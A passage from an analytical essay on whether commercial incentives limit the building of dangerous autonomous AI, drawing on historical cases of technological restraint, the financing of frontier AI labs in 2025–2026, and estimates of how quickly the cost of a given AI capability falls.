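These failures are good evidence that willing people with money may be unable to build what they want. They are weaker evidence that such people will keep failing if they keep trying. The chemical programme went from its first experiments to a fatal attack in little more than a year, and the police shut it down only after the attack in Tokyo.

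### Products that exist but hardly sell

New antibiotics are the best example of a valuable technology that the market neglects. Resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. But doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to stop bacteria from becoming resistant to them, and may use the better ones even less, which limits sales. Bringing one to market can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The American company Achaogen won approval for its antibiotic plazomicin in 2018, sold very little of it, and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

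Governments and charities pay for some of what companies will not. The American government had helped to fund Achaogen's research, and since 2022 the British health service has paid a fixed annual fee for each of two antibiotics, however much its doctors prescribe. New antibiotics still appear, but too slowly, which supports the idea that poor returns can hold back a technology for decades despite strong non-commercial reasons to build it. The comparison with dangerous AI is imperfect because one new antibiotic does not end the shortage, whereas a single dangerous agent might be enough to cause serious harm.

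Governments paid for supersonic passenger flight although it made no commercial sense. Britain and France spent well over £1 billion on Concorde in the money of the time, many times the first estimate, largely for prestige and to support their aircraft industries. Only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. They burned a lot of fuel, and their sonic booms kept them to routes over the sea. Concorde last flew in 2003. The United States also funded a supersonic airliner, but Congress stopped paying for it in 1971, before it had flown.

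Airline passengers lost supersonic flight for decades, but the capability remained available to anyone who would pay for it. Air forces flew faster than sound throughout, because their reasons for doing so did not depend on ticket sales. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to lift a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land.

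Human reproductive cloning may be the strongest case of restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996 after 277 attempts, and a team in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly shown that a cloned human exists. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since companies clone pet dogs for about $50,000. A human clone would cost more because it would need many eggs and surrogate mothers, but a rich enthusiast might still be able to afford one.

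Dozens of countries forbid it, and most scientists are horrified by the likely miscarriages and malformed babies. A doctor who tried it would risk prison and losing their career, so L would be large and would fall on the doctor personally. Demand is also weak, because fertility clinics offer most people other ways to have a child. It is hard to say which of these matters most.

A similar norm failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although most of his colleagues thought it far too early to try. A court sent him to prison for three years. Nearly everyone else who could have edited an embryo had held back, but one small team was enough to break the norm.

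### Temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts has studied "resisted technological temptations", cases in which people hold back from a technology that seems worth having. One example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. Dozens of governments could afford that, but none has done it. They fear side effects and being blamed for any bad weather that follows. Researchers at Harvard gave up even a small outdoor experiment in 2024, after years of opposition.

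This restraint may not last. The start-up Stardust raised $60 million in 2025 to develop the technology, presumably hoping that governments will one day buy it. If so, investors are paying to prepare the technology for use while governments can still say they have not decided to use it.

Another case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Early in the covid pandemic, tens of thousands of people volunteered for such trials. The British government put £33.6 million into a programme, a tiny sum beside the cost of a lockdown, but researchers did not infect the first of 36 volunteers until March 2021, when ordinary trials had already shown that several vaccines worked. Concern about the ethics of infecting healthy people caused much of the delay. Grace gives a longer-lasting example in *Let's think about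 slowing down AI* (2022). American regulators banned vaccines made from group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year.

These cases show that people don't always build what they can profit from. They also suggest that restraint can be unwise, since the streptococcus ban may have led to many deaths. But they can't show how common restraint is, because researchers went looking for examples of it. The lists also leave out secret projects. A similar survey in 1985 might have included biological weapons among the technologies that the great powers had given up, although the Soviet Union was secretly developing them.

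### Does everything possible get built in the end?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a conditional yes. His technological completion conjecture, from *Superintelligence* (2014), is that unless efforts at scientific and technological development effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

The conjecture is about capabilities, not products, so most of the cases do not contradict it. Airlines stopped flying Concorde, but people can still fly faster than sound. Aum could not make a working biological weapon, but the Soviet Union could. Human cloning looks more like a counterexample, although thirty years is a short time and the conjecture has no deadline. Defending the conjecture by calling human cloning unimportant is a little too convenient, because anything people never built could easily be called unimportant.

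Bostrom's conjecture depends on what it means for development to cease. If he means science and technology in general, only something like a collapse of civilisation would count as ceasing, and a permanent ban on one technology would prove the conjecture wrong. If he means efforts towards the technology in question, a permanent ban would be consistent with the conjecture, but the conjecture would mean little more than that people who never stop trying will succeed. The general reading fits his wording better and is the more interesting claim. History supports it only weakly, because we can observe only a few centuries of technology, and a ban that has lasted fifty years may still fail later.

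Bostrom still argues that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. If his conjecture is true, somebody will eventually build dangerous autonomous AI unless development stops first. But it would matter a great deal whether this took five years or a hundred, and whether good safeguards came first. Unfavourable commercial incentives could be very useful for delaying such AI, even if they could not prevent it for ever.

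### What competition selects

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist now at Google DeepMind, described in 2015 how competition could make some technologies hard to avoid. A society that adopts a technology with large military or economic advantages becomes richer or stronger. Its rivals have to adopt the technology too, or they fall behind and perhaps lose their independence. People may have real choices about a technology at first, but over a long enough period, societies that made the less competitive choice either reverse it or disappear. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism.

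The claim is about the large scale. Someone who studies one laboratory over five years will see the influence of personalities, budgets and accidents everywhere, and will conclude that things might have gone differently. Dafoe argues that this conclusion is compatible with the pattern across countries over two centuries, in which nearly all of them ended up with railways and rifles.

Japan could neglect guns for as long as it was isolated from military competition. Its Tokugawa rulers tightly controlled gun-making from the seventeenth century, when they had no serious rival at home and kept most foreigners out. This worked for more than two hundred years. American warships arrived in 1853, and within fifteen years opponents with modern weapons had overthrown the government.

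The same idea explains most of the cases above better than Bostrom's conjecture, because it predicts which technologies people can leave alone. A country without human cloning or supersonic airliners does not fall behind its neighbours in any way that matters. The atomic bomb seemed to offer a decisive advantage, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years after the United States. Germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, so the United States could give them up safely.

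Countries can choose to go without even a decisive weapon. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many more could build them. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection instead. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as the threats around it faded. Countries feel less pressure to compete when they can get security another way, and a treaty on AI would have to offer roughly that.

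Dafoe's mechanism also takes time, because it works through some groups succeeding and others failing. It does not apply to Aum, which gained no advantage from its weapons and destroyed itself by using them. In the long run, competition should also favour companies whose AI does what they want over companies whose AI ruins them, as optimists about markets expect, but only if some companies survive and learn from the ruin of others, which they could not do if a catastrophe struck everyone at once.

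Believing that a technology is unavoidable can also help make it so. Dotson (2015) criticises this belief and studies how people come to hold it. In the race example, each firm builds only if it is fairly sure that its rival will. If an expert persuades both firms that such systems are inevitable, both will build, and the expert will seem to have been right. This is a reason to be careful with both Dafoe's account and Bostrom's, since many of the people who now say that nobody can stop AI are in the business of building it.

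### How AI differs from these cases

Most of these technologies did one thing. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which made many other inventions possible, rather than to any particular weapon. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, contrast general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer with narrow ones such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They argue that general-purpose technologies may have the most profound military effects.

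A general-purpose technology is much harder to give up. A country can ban human cloning and lose almost nothing else, but if it stopped developing AI it could fall behind in medicine, manufacturing and defence at once. If Dafoe is right about competition, the pressure to develop AI will be stronger than it was in any of the cases of restraint. B is also larger, because many kinds of customer share the cost of one model. The Manhattan Project got its $2 billion from a single buyer, whereas an AI company can raise money from investors who expect it to sell widely, and governments spend on AI as well.

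AI is also far cheaper to copy. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and a country that stole the bomb's design still had to build its own plants. An AI company's main product is a file of weights, which other people can run without paying for the training again. So if one developer made an exception to a general policy of restraint, its model could spread in a way that Concorde never did.

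Copying a trained model may also weaken the obstacle that defeated Aum. The cult could buy equipment and textbooks but not the experience of people who had done the work before. A copied model may supply some of that practical skill, though a model that can explain how to grow anthrax still can't do the lab work. An attack through computer networks requires no lab work, so Aum's failures are a poor guide to what a similar group could do with a capable agent.

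Training a frontier model from scratch is like enriching uranium in that it needs expensive equipment from a few suppliers and buildings that are hard to hide. This makes restraint more practical than it would be for software that anyone could write, at least until falling costs let more people train equally capable models.

Finally, the dangerous part of AI is hard to separate from the rest. Regulators could ban sonic booms over land without grounding subsonic aircraft, and doctors can offer fertility treatment without cloning people. Nuclear technology is harder to separate, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Nobody has a comparable measurement for the network-repair agent, which finds a weakness in the same way whether it will fix the weakness or use it to break in.

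## Who pays for frontier AI

Many groups pay for frontier AI, including software customers, advertisers, bondholders and a few states. Whether anyone could build it without commercial incentives depends first on how much it would cost.

### What a frontier model costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates what developers spent on 45 models, each among the ten largest of its time by training compute. The estimates include electricity and a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of its working life the final training run used up. By this measure, the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the counterpart of a $10 million model would cost nearly $140 million three years later. The paper projects that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by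 2027.

Developers pay for staff and many experiments as well as the final training run. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI attributes about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to research and training, and the other half to serving customers. If the split is the same in 2026, research and training will take about $25 billion.

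The cost of building, C, depends on what the builder wants to do. Training one very large model might cost a few billion dollars, and copying last year's best model might cost much less. Staying at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and few organisations could pay that without selling something.

### Profits and borrowing at the largest firms

Four companies build most of the data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares their plans for capital spending (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips) in 2026.

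| | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The October total is about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. Only part of that total is for frontier models, since Amazon also builds warehouses and much of the computing serves ordinary business customers. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute goes to organisations other than the leading laboratories.

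Until recently, these firms could easily pay for this from their existing businesses. In the first nine months of 2025, their operations brought in $402 billion and they invested $257 billion. In the same months of 2026, they brought in $498 billion and invested $497 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

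They have borrowed to make up the difference. The five largest cloud companies, including Oracle, issued about $35 billion of debt a year between 2020 and 2024 and $93 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026 they issued $218 billion of bonds (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). Bank of America forecast that their capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to the same article.

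Borrowing gives outsiders more say over whether the spending continues. A company that spends its own profits has to persuade only its board, but one that borrows also has to persuade lenders, who can refuse or charge more interest. Lenders mainly care about being repaid, though, so they have little reason to consider harm to others unless it threatens repayment.

When a company funds AI out of its profits, its motives are also hard to determine. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the bigger risk. The spending could be a commercial bet or an expression of his personal ambition, and Meta's accounts would not show which.

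### What customers pay for

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this arose mainly because the company's rising value made its convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) worth more. Anthropic lost $693 million on its ordinary operations over the half-year, but made a profit of nearly $1 billion on them in the second quarter. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company had about $3.45 billion in cash left after running costs and capital spending.

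OpenAI has not published its accounts, so most of its figures come from unnamed sources. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites press reports on an investor presentation that put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and its operating loss at $10.9 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and lost $567 million. The Financial Times put OpenAI's loss at about $13.5 billion with staff share awards included, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

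*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) cites people familiar with the company's finances, who said it would burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment, according to *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026). The company expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. If the 2026 figures are right, it will spend roughly $80 billion in 2026, and customers will cover less than half of that.

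Anthropic is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that frontier AI might not pay at all, since its customers now cover nearly all its costs, including research. OpenAI's position is less clear. It had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). That would last about two and a half years at the rate OpenAI expects to use cash in 2027. But it was struggling to raise another $20 billion, and had already lowered its target from $30 billion.

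Anthropic's good results also depend on further growth. Tully counts $630 billion in computing contracts, of which Anthropic must pay 70 per cent whether or not it uses the capacity. That $441 billion equals about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts different contracts and puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that misjudging the growth of demand by one year could bankrupt the company.

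These contracts make it harder for a developer to stop. A firm has no commercial reason to rent $10 billion of computing to train and run a model that will bring in $8 billion. But if it signed a non-cancellable contract last year, when it expected higher demand, it owes the $10 billion anyway, and building the model cuts its loss from $10 billion to $2 billion. In the build condition, C includes only the costs a developer can still avoid, so a firm that has overcommitted may build a system it would not have chosen to pay for from the start. If the firm then discovers that the system is dangerous, cancelling it means losing the full $8 billion in revenue.

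Anthropic's suppliers and their lenders carry some of the risk. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, describes another arrangement in which a separate company borrowed $35 billion to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt. These suppliers and lenders ultimately depend on Anthropic's customers too, but their money lets the company expand years before those customers pay.

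### Could donations have paid for it?

OpenAI tried to fund frontier research with donations. Its founders announced in December 2015 that it would be a non-profit, free from financial obligations, and that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later said that the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. It also says its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise.

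In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its non-profit, in which investors could make a limited profit. It said it needed to spend billions on computing and on attracting talented people. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. In December 2024 OpenAI said that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted ordinary shares and a more conventional structure. It removed the limit on profits in October 2025, though the non-profit kept about a quarter of the company and the power to appoint its board.

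OpenAI's statements are self-interested. Its leaders wanted the change, and some of the statements come from a dispute with Elon Musk, an early donor who sued over the change. But Musk seems to have agreed about the need for money. In a 2018 email that OpenAI later published, he told its leaders that the work needed billions a year immediately. OpenAI's cash needs have since grown so much that all the donations it received would cover about a day of the cash burn reported for 2026.

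The case shows that donors did not pay enough to keep one laboratory competitive with Google. It is weaker evidence that donors could never pay for a dangerous system. The Gates Foundation planned to spend about $9 billion in 2026, enough to pay many times over for the final training run of any model that Cottier and colleagues studied. The Allen Institute for AI, another non-profit, still trains and publishes language models, though not frontier ones. Donations may therefore be enough for a developer willing to be a few years behind the frontier.

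### Laboratories with nothing to sell

A laboratory without customers can still raise far more from investors than OpenAI raised from donors. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They said that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, that they would do nothing else until then, and that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. The company raised $1 billion within three months and about $2 billion more in 2025, when investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also raised $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product.

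A company's lack of sales is weak evidence about whether its investors have a commercial motive. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the price of its share sale. If an investor thinks Safe Superintelligence has a 3 per cent chance of becoming equally valuable and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is $45 billion. Buying shares at a valuation of $32 billion would then be reasonable, at least before accounting for the years of waiting and for new shares that dilute the investor's stake.

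Laboratories with no product weaken one argument for relying on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to reject AI that they can't control, but a laboratory with no product has no customers to reject its AI, and may build its most dangerous system before it has any. Its investors have a reason to ask whether anyone will eventually buy the system, but they can't test it before it exists. The main limit on such a laboratory is that $3 billion is small compared with OpenAI's compute budget. It has to find a cheaper method, raise much more or start selling something.

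Profits from an unrelated business can also fund AI research. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its early models. Liang Wenfeng, who ran both, told an interviewer that curiosity about AGI mattered more to him than quick returns. If we take him at his word, he got close to the frontier largely for non-commercial reasons, though he first needed a very profitable fund to pay for the work.

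### What states could pay

Governments have much more money than donors, but public programmes have mostly been small by the industry's standards. In 2023 an American task force proposed a shared computing service for researchers that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. OpenAI would spend that much in less than three weeks under its 2026 compute budget. In 2025 the European Union announced €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of that year OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The European chips would be newer and faster, but the gap would still be large.

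China mixes public and private money more closely. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese investment in AI would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan that year ($84 billion to $98 billion), with the government supplying about 400 billion yuan. This estimate is weak evidence about who pays for frontier models, because much of the money goes to chip factories and data centres, and the involvement of local governments and state-owned firms makes it hard to say what counts as public. The leading Chinese models come from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

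Some states invest in commercial developers instead. Tom's Hardware lists MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, among the expected investors in OpenAI's latest funding round. A state may do this to make money, gain influence or secure access to the technology, and only the first is a commercial incentive.

A state could pay far more if it treated AI as a national emergency. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) uses the Apollo moon programme as a guide. At its height, Apollo took about 0.8 per cent of American national income, equivalent to roughly $240 billion a year today. The essay estimates that if the government spent that much and pooled the country's AI chips, it could complete a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027.

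So the American state could finance a frontier project even if every investor withdrew, though $240 billion is only a third of what the four largest firms planned to spend in 2026. The estimate also relies on chips that companies have already bought, and a state would start with far less if investors had never paid for them. A project of this size would be hard to hide because it would use a noticeable share of the world's chips and as much electricity as several large power stations produce. It is less certain that smaller secret programmes would be detected.

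The US defence department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, mainly for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. These may be dangerous, but most can do only a few things, and the money was not for training frontier models. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Each contract's maximum value is about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

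Armies currently fund little of the development of frontier models, but they can buy access to models that other customers have paid for. This access lets armies with only a modest interest in AI achieve much more. A defence department that would never spend $25 billion a year on research can get much of what that research produces for $200 million.

### Control of chips and cloud

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to its *Who owns the world's compute?*. The data do not cover every chip and could easily miss a secret military purchase.

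Ownership and use differ, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents, are:

| Developer | Compute in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

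The cloud companies could use their position to decide who gets to build frontier AI. Anthropic warns investors that these companies compete with it and might favour their own models. It also depends on them for sales, since 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic relies heavily on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for advanced chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

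But a company lists risks in a prospectus partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so the warning is poor evidence that anyone has cut off a rival. SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, has instead agreed to rent Anthropic computing for up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceXAI would have to give up about $3.1 billion a month to hold Anthropic back. The profit motive makes chip owners less likely to refuse such deals, even when refusing would be safer.

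Contracts can restrict research more directly. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said in November 2025 that an agreement with OpenAI had until recently prevented Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself. Microsoft could afford the work but held back for years in return for access to OpenAI's models. It began pursuing AGI independently once the two companies had renegotiated.

### What investors ask for

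Investors have changed how AI companies are organised. SoftBank agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the sum could fall by half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. Google has promised Anthropic a further $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets, and Amazon has promised it up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions.

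There is much less evidence that investors demand particular capabilities or object to safety work. The targets in Google's agreement might be for revenue, which would reward autonomy only if customers paid for it. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that AI companies face pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly statements by critics and people in the industry, and this pressure would be hard to separate from the pressure that competitors already exert.

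Founders can also protect themselves from investors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as leaving its founders largely in charge through a special class of share, until enough of them have left and a trust takes over. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised at the share sale that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure and would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe. This kind of control lets founders be either more careful or more reckless than shareholders would like.

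### Which research gets the money

Revenue affects which abilities developers work on. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use its models to write software and do office work, so it has a strong reason to make better coding agents. It also has a reason to use them itself. According to Mowshowitz, the central business plan in the prospectus is to have AI systems help build their successors, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledges new models might then arrive faster than it can evaluate them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund "a race to more autonomous AI".

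A more general argument is that concentrated money favours large general-purpose models over collections of specialised ones. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) says that the leading companies expect whoever has the most capable general model to win most of the market. Users also prefer one interface that does everything, so a specialised model may attract few customers even if it is better at its own task. The paper proposes software that sends each request to the most suitable of thousands of models, with separate "judge" models to check qualities such as accuracy. This would be close to what Drexler had in mind, and might make it easier to limit what each part can do.

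The paper offers little direct evidence that a different distribution of money would have produced different research. Large general models may have become dominant because they work better. Several of its authors work at Martian, an AI company with an interest in the alternative. The best evidence would come from comparing similar laboratories with different sources of funding, but there are few frontier laboratories and they copy one another. OpenAI worked on games, robots and language models while donations funded it. It sold access to a language model in 2020, after it had taken on investors. That fits the paper's argument, but language models were also improving quickly.

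### Who can refuse

A small number of suppliers can refuse customers they distrust, including governments. The US defence department was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, when it fell out with the company over the terms of use. Anthropic did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but he did not object to the weapons in principle and offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

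In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production. Anthropic sued in March. According to Hindustan Times, a judge in California ruled in Anthropic's favour, a judge in Washington sided with the government in a narrower case, and both sides are appealing.

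The refusal did not visibly damage Anthropic's business. Its revenue rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter, after the designation, although it might have risen further without the dispute. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company still lists the Pentagon among its risks for investors. Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because it had so many other customers. A laboratory that depended on military contracts would have found refusing much harder.

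The department still had access to a frontier model after the refusal. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the government's decision. OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but critics doubted that the wording would prevent either. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the department gave up anything it had wanted from Anthropic.

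A supplier's refusal is more effective when the buyer has fewer alternatives. If each of four suppliers independently had an even chance of refusing a dangerous use, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen, compared with half the time for a single supplier. The decisions would not be independent, though, because the other suppliers have seen what happened to Anthropic. Its sales may encourage them to refuse, or they may decide that a dispute with the government is not worth having. Whatever they decide, the Defense Production Act might let a government use a model like Anthropic's, which was built before the dispute began, without the developer's consent.

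## What can be built with little money

Most groups cannot afford to build a frontier model, but they can wait until the abilities they want become cheaper. Dangerous autonomous AI does not have to be the most capable system of its year, so a group with a strong non-commercial motive and a modest budget might build it a few years after a rich company could have.

### Why the same ability gets cheaper

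Better algorithms and training data let a developer reach the same result with less compute. Falling chip prices also make that compute cheaper, but slowly. *AI accelerating AI progress*, an undated slide deck that draws on Epoch AI's figures, estimates that compute in the largest training runs grew about 4-fold a year over a decade. Higher spending accounted for about 3-fold growth a year and cheaper compute for only 1.3-fold. A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method often called distillation. Once somebody releases a model's weights, everyone else can skip most of the training.

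Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to build today and a group has $10 million. The cost has to fall 100-fold. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the number of years the group has to wait is

ln(100) / ln(r)

The table gives the wait for three rates of progress in algorithms, with and without cheaper chips.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait | Wait if compute also gets 1.3 times cheaper each year |
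|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

A group with $1 million instead of $10 million would wait only one and a half times as long. If the cost falls 6-fold each year, that means 3.9 years instead of 2.6. The rate of progress affects the wait much more than the budget does, and researchers disagree about that rate.

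### How quickly do algorithms improve?

The usual estimate is that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 3-fold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so it is a poor guide to the cost of agents, whose abilities depend heavily on this later training.

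*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds faster progress, at about 6-fold a year. Its method combines results from many standard tests into one score for each model, then assumes that

score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises the score, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k was about 0.168. A year of better algorithms therefore raised the score as much as multiplying the compute by about 6 (e^(0.297/0.168)).

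This figure is very uncertain because the value of k comes from only three families of models, all made by Meta. The oldest family implies a 5-fold yearly improvement, the next 4-fold and the newest 20-fold. Including the uncertainty in each estimate, the range is from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. Progress looks faster, at about 9-fold a year, among the models with the most efficient algorithms, which are not always the most capable.

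MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates how quickly the least compute used to reach a given level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025, which is closer to what the waiting group needs to know. MIRI is a research institute that warns against building superintelligence. For each level, the essay includes only models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had used. The median fall across levels is 16-fold a year. A weighted average is 60-fold, but the author chose the weights by judgement. The author forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

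Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier. Followers know that the ability is possible, can read about some of the methods, and can learn from the leader's model. They can also tune their models to well-known tests, which makes their progress look better than it is. Shah, who discussed the essay online, agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catching up. I think 6-fold to 16-fold a year is a reasonable guess for a group that copies an existing ability, though the evidence is also consistent with much slower or faster progress.

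None of these rates applies to an ability that nobody has yet achieved. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, found that the compute needed for a given standard of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. This figure leaves out the work that made the standard achievable. With the methods of a few decades earlier, no realistic amount of compute would have been enough, so the true improvement was vastly larger. The waiting group cannot assume that a new ability will start at $1 billion and get cheaper, because somebody has to achieve it first.

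### Do small builders get the same gains?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that algorithmic progress has mainly benefited developers with a lot of compute. They took a small language model, undid the main innovations of recent years, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the innovations they tested had reduced the compute needed by less than 10-fold. Including published estimates for innovations they could not test, the reduction was still less than 100-fold. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

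They believe most of the difference comes from algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. The main example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design they compared it with at one level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. They calculate that at 2023 compute levels, an early transformer's advantage would have reached 352-fold.

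That last figure is an extrapolation, since their models had fewer than 30 million parameters. The older design might also have done better if researchers had spent as long learning how to scale it up. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found the same effect negligible in its data.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms might have improved only 20-fold in a decade for a training run of 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from chips. Even if they are right, this may not limit the group with $10 million very much, because it could pay for a far larger run. An H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its maximum speed does 10^16 operations in about 25 seconds, which costs about one cent if the chip rents for $2 an hour. At the same price, $10 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24 operations, about a third of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.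 Transformers have a very large advantage at that scale.

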